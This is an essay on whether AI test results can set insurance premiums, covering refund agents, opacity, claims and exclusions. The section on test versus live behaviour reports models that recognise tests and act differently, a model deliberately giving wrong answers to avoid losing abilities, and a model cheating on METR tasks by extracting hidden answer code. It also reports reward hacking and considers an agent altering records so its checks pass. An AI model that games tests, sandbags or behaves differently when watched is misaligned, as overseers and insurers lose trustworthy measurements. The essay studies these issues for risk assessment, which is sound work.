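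An insurer could test the assumption by giving reviewers a mix of correct and incorrect decisions, with explanations for only half of the reviewers. If reviewers caught 40% of the errors without explanations and 55% with them, the discount should reflect the extra 15 points, less the cost of any correct decisions that the explanations led reviewers to overturn. The insurer would be measuring the combined outputs of the person and the system, so it would not have to judge whether the explanations were true.

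### Approval without an explanation

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, a position paper by Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), responds to the demand for explanation. They agree that evidence about a model's internals is useful for deciding whether to deploy it, but they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive condition. In May 2026, the paper's project page listed it as under review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

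Their main comparison is with surgeons. Hospitals let a surgeon operate on the strength of examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, malpractice liability and the power to withdraw her licence, without needing a theory of how she thinks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already treats some AI in a similar way, authorising AI-enabled devices whose internal mechanisms nobody fully understands.

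The comparison is good for an insurer but, like the comparison with lawyers, is weaker for failures that many users of a model share. The medical precedent is also incomplete. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a review that found that only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release. Regulators have therefore accepted opaque devices much more consistently than they have required the monitoring that is supposed to make opacity tolerable.

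Explanations can also be unreliable. One study the paper cites found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often do not mention hints they used. The refund agent might likewise write that a purchase fell within the return window when the deciding factor was the customer's threat to sue. An insurer that graded the written reason would judge the decision sound. The trace is better evidence here because it shows whether the agent looked up the purchase date.

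Accurate knowledge of the internals can mislead too. In a clinical study that *The Open-Box Fallacy* also cites, Basu and colleagues could detect information about hazards in a model's internal activity 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its output. An insurer that priced from the internal activity would have expected far fewer dangerous answers than patients would have received. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding a model does not guarantee control over it. But the same result can also support access to internals, because they contained warnings that the outputs lacked. A monitor that detected those warnings might have alerted a doctor in time, if it did not raise too many false alarms.

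The paper concedes that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, where a model behaves well only as long as doing so serves some other aim. But it argues that not every deployment should have to wait for such an inspection. That seems right for a refund agent with a payment limit. It is less convincing for an agent with access to a bank's whole payment system, because past good behaviour would not limit the damage from a single change of conduct.

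In place of an explanation, *The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes a checklist called Verification Coverage. It asks whether a deployment has

- a defined domain
- outputs that someone can check
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- stated conditions for withdrawing the system

Each of the six items scores 0 or 1, and approval depends on the lowest score. A system with five of the six would score 83% on an equally weighted average, but its lowest score is 0, so it would not receive approval.

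An insurer could use the list to set conditions of cover, but not premiums. The read-only analyst and the finance department from the database migration example could both score six out of six, even though their expected claims differ by a factor of more than 130.

### Who gains from opacity

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat opacity partly as a choice, whereas the argument so far has treated it as a fact about the technology. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has interests of their own. In Cofone and Strandburg's account, companies and public bodies that make decisions with algorithms act on the public's behalf, and secrecy can hide bias, errors or a lack of effort.

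They mainly object to deliberate secrecy, which companies defend by citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system. They are also sceptical of claims that an algorithm is too complex to explain. Whoever deploys the algorithm chose how complex it would be, and a simpler one often performs nearly as well. Even if nobody can follow the calculations, the company can disclose what it designed the system to do and what data it learned from. The forum post *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message* similarly complains that AI companies call their systems unknowable to avoid answering questions with evidence.

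The point about simpler algorithms applies better to credit scores than to language-model agents, since no short formula can process a customer's email and carry on a conversation. But the general warning is still useful to an insurer. A retailer that has not kept its logs may find it convenient to say that nobody can know why its AI system did something. Insurers can also benefit from that claim, because an unknowable risk seems to justify a high loading or an exclusion.

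Cofone and Strandburg would use outputs to decide when to ask for more information. If errors are lopsided or fall much more heavily on some groups, the company would have to explain the pattern or disclose more, perhaps only to an auditor. The refund agent discussed earlier got 40 test requests wrong, 36 of them by refusing valid refunds. Its mistakes nearly always save the retailer money, so the retailer should have to explain them. There may be an innocent reason, such as instructions to refuse whenever a receipt is unclear, and an auditor could check that quickly by reading the instructions.

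Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. An insurer should apply this only to things the applicant controls. A retailer that will not share its logs may have something to hide, but one that cannot share the model's weights probably just never received them from the provider.

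### What added access is worth

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system, however that system works internally. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. For an insurer, that depends on whether the extra access would change its estimate of losses enough to justify the cost.

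Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers that use the same model. It estimates a 1% chance that a hidden flaw in the model will cost it $50 million in the coming year, so its expected loss is $500,000. To be able to pay every claim in 99.5% of years, it must hold the full $50 million, which costs $5 million a year at a 10% cost of capital. A white-box audit of the model costs $1 million, finds 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to about 0.2%, which is below the 0.5% the insurer is willing to accept. It can then release the $50 million, which saves several times the cost of the audit.

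If the audit finds only 40% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.6%. The insurer still has to hold the $50 million, and it has spent $1 million to reduce expected claims by about $200,000. The audit breaks even at a detection rate of about 50%. Under a capital rule without a sharp cut-off, the required capital would change more gradually, but the value of the audit would still depend on how many serious flaws it finds.

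There seems to be no direct evidence on whether seeing more than outputs helps underwriters estimate losses. Brundage and colleagues describe the kinds of problem that each level of audit should detect, but give no detection rates. *Algorithmic Insurance* assumes the effect of transparency, and *The Open-Box Fallacy* relies on studies of model behavior that it doesn't connect to insurance claims. In a direct test, two groups of underwriters would estimate losses for the same systems, one seeing only the outputs and the other also able to examine the models and the companies' records. Researchers would then compare both sets of estimates with the claims that followed.

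Without such a test, an insurer has better grounds to pay for complete logs and an inspection of safeguards than for an interpretation of the model, because it can calculate how a phone channel missing from the logs or a working payment limit changes the premium. White-box access is easiest to justify for a model that many policyholders share, since one audit could affect the capital held against all of their policies. Even then, the insurer would be relying on a detection rate that nobody appears to have measured.

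## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

A premium calculated from tests is only as reliable as the assumption that the system will behave in use as it did under test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that all AI evaluation relies on some version of this assumption. An insurer has to assume that the tested cases represent the insured cases and that the system responds to both in the same way.

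Suppose requests fall into types. Let tᵢ be the share of the test that consists of type i and uᵢ its share of actual use, and let gᵢ and fᵢ be the failure rates on that type in the test and in use. Then

rate in use − rate in test = Σ (uᵢ − tᵢ) × gᵢ + Σ uᵢ × (fᵢ − gᵢ)

The terms with (uᵢ − tᵢ) are the error from testing the wrong mix of requests. New customers change the mix, and hostile users change it deliberately by sending the requests most likely to fail. The terms with (fᵢ − gᵢ) are the error from a system that responds differently in use than under test. An update to the model or its tools changes the responses, and a system that can tell when it is being tested may respond differently to the same request.

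### A different mix of cases

Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 4% of unusual ones, such as a gift bought abroad and returned without a receipt. A test made up only of routine requests gives a failure rate of 0.1% and expected claims of $30,000 a year. If 5% of actual requests are unusual, the true rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%

and expected claims are $88,500. The unusual requests cause about two thirds of the failures. A larger test of routine requests would not help, because it would only narrow the range around the wrong figure.

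Once the insurer has measured the failure rate for each type of message, it can reprice for a new mix by counting how many incoming messages are of each type. But next year's losses may come from a type that no one thought to measure.

### Gallagher Re's objection

Public benchmarks, which score models on fixed sets of tasks, resemble the mix of tasks in insured use less than any test of refund requests does. In June 2026 the broker Gallagher Re objected in its report *Anthropic's Fourth Way* that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose" (quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership).

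*Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95% on a benchmark of advanced science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98% on a programming benchmark. Scores this close to the maximum hardly separate good risks from bad ones. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Gallagher Re adds that narrow tests push models to become more alike, and that current methods don't measure whether several policyholders' systems would fail together. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) cites Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, who says insurers care about how models fail and how often, while benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions.

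The objection is right about science quizzes and programming puzzles, but it is much weaker against a random sample of a retailer's own requests, which reviewers mark against the retailer's refund policy. Gallagher Re seems to accept this. According to the trade magazine Global Reinsurance, the broker wants tests that use real-world inputs and adversarial conditions, and that continue as developers update their models. Pocock says on the broker's website that benchmarking methods must "evolve significantly", but does not say that insurers should give up on them. The point about joint failure still holds, because a sample from one retailer cannot show whether a hundred others will fail at the same time.

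### Updates to the model or its tools

Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other manufacturers' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them after a firmware update. The test results were accurate until the update changed how the printers behaved.

A language model's behaviour can change a good deal between versions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, compare an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 with the released model. In one scenario, the model must record readings that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify them. The rate of bad actions fell from 95.2% in the experimental version to 0.7% in the released one. In another scenario, the model encounters information that scoring well will have consequences it may try to avoid, such as losing some of its abilities. The rate of bad actions,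 mainly deliberate wrong answers, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

These scenarios are designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the experimental version had not yet had safety training, so an ordinary update would probably change a refund agent's behaviour much less. But an insurer should worry that the changes went in opposite directions, because a newer version may be safer overall and still be worse at the one thing the policy covers.

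Losses can also change while the model stays the same, so an insurer can't detect every such change by asking whether the model has changed. Suppose the retailer's order system starts showing the delivery date instead of the purchase date. The agent still applies the 30-day return window correctly to the date shown, so it now pays for returns that are a few days late. If 1% of requests fall into those few days, the retailer makes 2,000 improper payments a year and loses $300,000.

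### Hostile users

Fraudsters choose their requests, so no sample of honest customers represents them. A tester can play the fraudster instead. If 25 of 100 attempts at a trick succeed, the expected loss is

attempts per year × 25% × $150

With 200 attempts a year, the loss is $7,500. If the trick spreads online and 20,000 people try it, the loss is $750,000. The test result is the same in both cases because the test doesn't measure how many people will try it. That number depends on how much they can gain and how quickly the trick spreads.

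Some evidence suggests that hard cases are a poor guide to ordinary failure rates. In their study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues examined real prompts that OpenAI keeps because they made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the live rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about what chance would give. The study didn't measure how well such prompts predict attacks, though they may be useful for that. An insurer could reasonably use adversarial tests to decide which safeguards and limits to require, and estimate the frequency of attacks from fraud records.

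Tests built from real incidents look more promising. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and turned the failures into adversarial tests. It says that improving the results on those tests also made the model's behaviour safer in live use. This is the developer's own account, but it describes the kind of link between test and use that an underwriter needs.

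### A system that detects the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. The instruments measured the emissions correctly, but the results did not predict what the cars would emit on the road.

A system can come to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking the replication rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every episode except those.

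In one of the paper's examples, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The company initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%, where misaligned means that it writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes every test, that chance drops below 1 in 20,000, because a misaligned one would pass them all with a probability of only 0.99^1000. But a misaligned assistant that recognised every test would always pass, so a clean result would leave the chance at 50%. If it recognised 90% of the tests, only the other 100 would provide any evidence, and passing them all would lower the chance to about 27%.

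Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one of each at random, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model did best in all three commercial families. However, a model that can recognise tests when asked may never do so unprompted.

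During one stage of o3's training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked how often the model's reasoning mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This stage included no alignment training, yet the share rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, while staying at zero on capability tests. In many of the alignment scenarios, the rate of bad actions stayed high or increased even as the model mentioned tests more often. However, an earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that such remarks influenced what the released o3 did. The rise therefore shows that test results may become harder to interpret, but it does not measure how much they differ from behaviour in use.

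The evidence on that difference is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. The gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it appears to be observed and when it does not. That result is reassuring for many purposes, but even a gap of one percentage point can matter to an insurer. If the refund agent's failure rate were one percentage point higher in use than in the test, it would make 2,000 extra improper payments a year, costing $300,000. That is five times the $60,000 in claims expected at a failure rate of 0.2%.

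Tests can also make a model look riskier than it is in use. *EvalDetectBench* notes that a model that recognises a simulation may behave worse in it because nothing it does there has consequences. An insurer relying on such a test would then charge too much.

Insurers can at least check whether a model's outputs show that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because it referred to being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. An underwriter could decline to quote for the same reason. The absence of such remarks is weaker evidence that a model does not recognise a test. When Heidari and colleagues gave six models a set of honesty tests, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, although the models' internal activity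 differed between tests and ordinary conversations.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more useful check, which compares safety tests with live traffic by how often the model's output mentions being tested. For Beam the two rates were similar, except on jailbreak tests, in which the tester tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. A model may therefore recognise tests of hostile use most easily.

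### A system that exploits the test

A model can also get a good result without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.

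| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR does not regard any of the figures as robust. The figures also measure how much the model can do, which is very different from how much it will cost an insurer.

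An insurer faces the same choice when it writes a scoring rule. Discarding suspicious attempts left METR without data on several of its longest tasks. Counting them as successes would be worse. If the refund agent can edit order records, it could change a purchase date so that a late return falls within the window. The payment would pass the automatic check, and the retailer would still lose $150. The check has to use a record that the agent cannot alter, and the insurer should count the edit as a failure even if the refund was valid.

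METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Insurers normally have reason to cut a premium when the failure rate falls. If a system can work out how its scorer operates, they should first check whether the failures have stopped or only become harder to see.

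The terms of such a test also matter. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An insurer that commissions a test should secure the right to see all the results.

### Sampling from live use

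A random sample of completed requests avoids much of this trouble, because it contains the real mix of customers and records how the agent behaved in use. But the sample describes last year's model, which may behave differently from the one being insured.

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave in use. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in live traffic to test the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

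The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the live rates. If a refund agent has a forecast rate of 0.2% and expected claims of $60,000, an error of up to a factor of two means the true figure could be between $30,000 and $120,000. A factor of five widens the range to between $12,000 and $300,000. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. An underestimate that large would mean the refund agent's expected claims were about $1.2 million instead of $60,000.

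Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the live product, not from using older conversations. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The insurer would have the same problem when testing the refund agent. To replay a request from March accurately, it would need the order database as it stood in March, because the current database may show that the retailer has already paid the refund, and the agent will react to that.

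Assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model also worked surprisingly well. Overall, the simulation did not beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So an insurer can use the previous model's rates when an update changes them little, and replays are most useful for finding out whether they have changed more than that.

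This evidence comes from consumer chats. The study excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, which together include most of what an insurer would cover. A retailer could still run the same kind of replay on its own logs. Outsiders without logs can use public collections of chats, which gave weaker but informative forecasts.

### Contract terms for a system that changes

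The simplest policy term requires the retailer to keep using the version that the insurer tested. This removes the risk that an update will change the model's behaviour, provided that the supplier offers fixed versions and the retailer can prove which one it ran. It doesn't reduce the risk from new customers, and it gives fraudsters more time to find weaknesses in the same version. It can also block improvements, such as a fix for a trick that has just become public. Suppliers retire old versions, so the policy must also specify what happens then.

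Another option is cover that ends when the system changes materially, but the word "materially" invites disputes after a loss. It would be clearer to list checkable events, such as a new model version, a new tool, rewritten instructions or a higher payment limit. The retailer controls most of these and can notify the insurer beforehand. But a supplier may update the model overnight, and automatic termination would then leave the retailer without cover before it knew of the change. A fairer clause would continue the cover for 30 days at a lower limit while someone repeats the test.

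The repeat test has to be large enough to reveal a change. Suppose the agent passes if it makes no more than 10 errors on 3,000 requests. The test would reject an agent that still fails on 0.2% of requests about 4% of the time, but it would pass one whose failure rate had doubled to 0.4% about 35% of the time. It takes less reviewing to run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 requests and check only those on which they disagree, because the others cannot affect the difference between their failure rates. If they disagree on 300 requests, and the old version is wrong on 20 of those and the new one on 80, the failure rate has risen by 60 in 30,000, or 0.2 percentage points, which is enough to double a rate of 0.2%.

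Munich Re insures the risk that a model will change instead of excluding it. Since 2018, according to an article in Insurance Thought Leadership, the company has sold a performance warranty that pays if a model's accuracy drifts below an agreed threshold. This is more useful to a customer than cover that ends after an update, but the insurer has to estimate how likely the drift is. Measured error rates also vary with the test set and the evaluator, according to the same article. The warranty should therefore specify the test and who will run it, because the insurer and the customer could otherwise get different but equally valid accuracy figures.

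Insurers can also re-rate the policy continuously, so that the premium follows the measured failure rate. If the refund agent's rate rises from 0.2% to 0.5% at the start of a month and the insurer adjusts the premium at the end, the insurer undercharges by only $7,500. From then on, the retailer's premium is based on expected claims of $12,500 a month instead of $5,000. This protects the insurer, but the retailer bears the cost of its agent's decline. The faster the premium follows the losses, the more the policy resembles a plan for the retailer to pay its own losses in instalments. As a compromise, the insurer could fix the premium for several months or cap each increase, and charge for that protection in advance.

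### When monitoring comes too late

Live monitoring works well for refund errors because they happen often and each one costs little. An insurer that checks every request can detect the rise in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.5% within about four days, by which time the extra errors have cost around $900.

A failure such as wiping the customer database might happen only once in a million requests but cost $1 million. At 200,000 requests a year, it adds $200,000 to expected annual claims, more than three times as much as the refund errors. Yet there is a 45% chance that it won't happen in the first four years, and the logs will show no sign of it until it has already caused a $1 million claim.

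Small errors can also add up before anyone notices them. Chubb, an insurer, warns in a guide for risk managers that an AI system may repeat one mistake across hundreds or thousands of transactions. If the retailer has the agent clear a backlog of 20,000 requests overnight, and an update makes it fail on 20% of them, the retailer loses $600,000 before anyone reads the morning's report. A daily limit on refunds would help.

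Monitoring can give earlier warning of a large loss if the system makes visible attempts that a safeguard blocks. Suppose an agent tries to delete a database table 50 times a year, and the permission system refuses each time. If one attempt in 1,000 would get through and each deletion would cause a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The insurer can count the attempts in the logs and test the safeguard separately on a copy of the database. If the safeguard blocks every one of about 3,000 test attempts, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 would get through. Testing the agent directly would take far more trials. This method works only if the test attempts resemble those the agent will make in use and the agent cannot reach the database without passing through the safeguard.

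## Whether observed behaviour predicts insured losses

Even if an insurer knew exactly how often a system would fail in use, it would still have to work out how many of those failures would become claims. The refund agent example doesn't show this problem, because each improper payment is itself the retailer's loss. Liability insurance, by contrast, pays when a policyholder owes money to someone else. An AI error costs a liability insurer money only if it harms someone, that person makes a claim, and both the law and the policy wording require payment.

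### From an error to a payment

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI system to answer its clients' tax questions. The system gives 100,000 answers a year, and 2% of them are wrong. The table shows what happens to the wrong answers, and all of its figures are invented.

| Step | Share of the previous row | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 2% of all answers | 2,000 |
| The client acts on it and loses money | 25% | 500 |
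| The client finds out and makes a claim | 10% | 50 |
| The firm is liable, or settles | 60% | 30 |
| The policy covers the claim | 80% | 24 |
| The loss is larger than the deductible | 50% | 12 |

If the insurer pays an average of $40,000 per claim, its expected payments are $480,000 a year. Only about one wrong answer in 167 leads to a payment.

Testing the answers only helps estimate the error rate in the first row. If reviewers found 60 errors in a sample of 3,000 answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 2.5%. At that rate, there would be 15 paid claims instead of 12. More testing would not reduce the uncertainty about the other five shares. If each were a quarter higher than the insurer thought, there would be 37 paid claims, and if each were a quarter lower, there would be 3.

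The chance that an error leads to a payment also differs between kinds of error. If 100 of the 2,000 wrong answers are serious and each has a 10% chance of leading to a payment, while the other 1,900 each have a 0.1% chance, there are again about 12 paid claims. If an update then halves the minor errors but doubles the serious ones, total errors fall by more than 40% while paid claims rise to about 21. An insurer that cut the premium because the error rate fell should have raised it.

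Liability policies usually also pay for legal defence, even against claims that fail. If each of the 40 claims this policy covers costs $15,000 to defend, the insurer spends $600,000 on lawyers, more than it pays in compensation.

The insured loss also depends on what counts as one claim. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Suppose the tax system gets one rule wrong and 50 clients lose $30,000 each, under a policy with a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per claim. The insurer pays $5,000 on each loss, or $250,000 in total, if these are 50 claims, but the full $1 million if they are one. Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy should say whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

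Many suits also settle privately, others take years, and public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever record what an incident cost. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing, deploying and learning from an AI agent takes about eight months, so if a claim takes three years to settle, the system that caused it may be four generations old by then.

### Wolf River Electric

Courts can affect the size of a loss more than the AI's output does. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar panel installer, sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026) describes the case. The complaint alleges that Google's AI made up damaging claims about the company, and that none of the pages it linked to reported that Minnesota's attorney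 general had ever sued Wolf River. Anyone can open the links to check whether they report such a lawsuit.

The cost is much harder to establish. The complaint describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract with the company because of what Google had published. In March 2025 the company's lawyers put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and less than three months later they estimated its damages at $110–210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of lost business. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether Google is liable, so these amounts are still allegations.

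If an insurer thought such a defendant had a 30% chance of losing, its expected payment would be $7.4 million at the first figure and $63 million at the highest. A policy limit of $25 million would make both about $7.5 million. The limit removes most of the uncertainty about severity, but the insurer still has to estimate the chance of losing. The expected payment would be $2.5 million if that chance were 10% and $15 million if it were 60%.

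Decisions in other cases do little to reduce that uncertainty. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, although the ChatGPT statement at issue was indisputably false. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says the court reasoned partly that the user knew ChatGPT might make things up. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), which only allows the case to continue. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, reports that a Munich court held Google responsible for AI Overviews that had falsely linked two publishers to fraudulent schemes. Google has said it will appeal.

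The plaintiff in the Delaware case alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot itself. According to Claims Journal (2026), the judge left that issue open. An insurer can record what a chatbot writes about its own design. Such statements are weak evidence of that design, but they may still be enough to prolong a lawsuit.

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, counted the eighth and ninth US lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output in June 2026. Even if all nine had ended and the plaintiffs had won three, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 7% to 70%. Unlike most of the earlier suits, the two new ones claim that the AI overstated allegations in real documents. Newspapers often face the same complaint, so past claims against them may be a better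 guide to these two suits than the other AI cases.

### Silent cover and exclusions

Insurance policies often don't make clear whether they cover AI errors. Silent cover is cover for AI losses under ordinary policies that neither mention nor price AI. Trout and colleagues, citing another source, state that silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover and so benefits if silent cover looks dangerous. The figure is still plausible because so few explicit policies exist, but it doesn't indicate how much insurers will have to pay.

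Trout and colleagues expect silent cover to lead to legal disputes. CSIS, a Washington think tank, is less worried for now because most people agree that today's broad business policies cover AI, but it fears that insurers will soon remove that cover.

Trout and colleagues also argue that underwriters underestimate the risk. In a survey of the Lloyd's market, nearly half of respondents thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in another survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, and a business can manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature system for governing agents. Trout and colleagues accept that underwriters may also have chosen to insure the better-run businesses, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

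Insurers have started to write AI exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the US, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own versions. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, so these figures do not measure how many customers have lost cover.

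A new exclusion can immediately change the number of claims an insurer expects to pay, even if the AI system stays the same. If new wording means the accounting firm's policy covers 10% of its claims instead of 80%, the insurer expects to pay 1.5 claims a year instead of 12, even though the firm's clients lose as much as before.

The wording can also be hard to apply. The standard form defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This puts a chatbot that only answers questions in the same category as an agent that moves money. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition includes a mammography classifier, whose only response is yes or no.

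Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion for losses that originate in the underlying model, such as outages and hallucinations (made-up false statements). This would protect insurers from a failure that hits thousands of customers at once. It could also exclude much of what a chatbot's owner wants to insure, because an invented refund policy is a hallucination. Trout and colleagues concede that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from how a customer set it up.

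### What insurers measure now

A few companies sell explicit cover, and they look at quite different evidence. The table draws mainly on Joerg Proeve's account of the market in Insurance Thought Leadership. Proeve is a consultant to insurers.

| Seller | Evidence it uses | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Its own evaluation of the model's performance | Pays if accuracy falls below a threshold or the outputs are discriminatory |
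| Armilla | Evaluations of more than 500 AI systems | Separate AI liability policy |
| AIUC | Thousands of simulated attacks, as part of certification | Insurance for certified systems, backed by the insurer Beazley |
| Testudo | Records of AI lawsuits | AI liability policy |
| Cowbell | AI factors, added to its cyber risk rating in July 2026 | Cyber policy |
| Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox | Revenue, headcount, industry and past claims | Technology liability policy with an AI clause |

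CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI cover at $25–50 million per customer. That would be ample for the accounting firm but would have covered less than half of the damages Wolf River now claims. Proeve describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as immaterial, and has seen no public demonstration of how to turn a test result into a price.

Munich Re insures the error itself, which avoids most of the steps between an error and a liability payment. If a mortgage-screening tool's accuracy falls below the agreed level, the lender can collect without waiting for a lawsuit. The insurer has to predict only the measurement specified in the policy. But as with a parametric trigger, the payout may not match what the tool's mistakes cost the lender.

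Testudo uses lawsuits, which contain information about liability and damages that no test of a model could provide. In its data, the cumulative number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, or nearly elevenfold. To turn such a count into a claim rate, an insurer also needs to know how much people used AI. In an index of public reports that AIUC compiled, incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew 4.5-fold each year, so the number of incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The index also treats very different incidents alike, and the most expensive ones seem to be getting worse.

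Armilla and AIUC test the systems themselves. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, includes requirements for limiting hallucinations, such as filters that check whether a source supports an answer, and citations that users can follow. To be certified, a system must reach set scores in tests by an outside evaluator, who repeats them every quarter. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and find that only AIUC-1 sets such scores. They disclose that three of them work for AIUC, and they also list the standard's disadvantages, including its rigidity and the burden it places on companies.

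The standard's stated score and frequent tests are useful to an insurer, but a certificate leaves out much of the information the insurer needs. If the pass mark is an error rate of 1%, systems with error rates of 0.1% and 0.9% both pass, although the second makes nine times as many mistakes. The insurer should base its prices on the scores and use the certificate only to decide which applicants to consider.

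A standard technology policy ignores an AI system's outputs. Two accounting firms of equal size would pay the same premium even if one firm's system erred on 1% of answers and the other's on 4%. One advantage of this approach is that insurers have a long record of claims against technology companies by size and industry, whereas nobody has published a comparable record linking claims to AI test scores.

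### When the evaluator also sells the cover

Insurance Thought Leadership objects that when Armilla or AIUC both evaluates and insures a system, the evaluation is not independent. Trout and colleagues see an advantage in the combination, because an insurer has to pay if a system it approved causes a disaster and therefore wants an honest test. An ordinary testing firm would lose little.

That defence is sound if the tester bears the losses. Both companies are coverholders, Lloyd's term for firms that sell policies on behalf of insurers. Suppose a coverholder earns a 20% commission on a $100,000 premium, and the system it has approved is expected to cause $150,000 in claims. The coverholder gains $20,000, and the insurer loses $70,000 on average. If the coverholder had to pay a fifth of the claims, it would lose $10,000 on average and would have reason to turn the customer away. A buyer or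 reinsurer should therefore ask how the tester is paid and how much it loses if its assessment is wrong.

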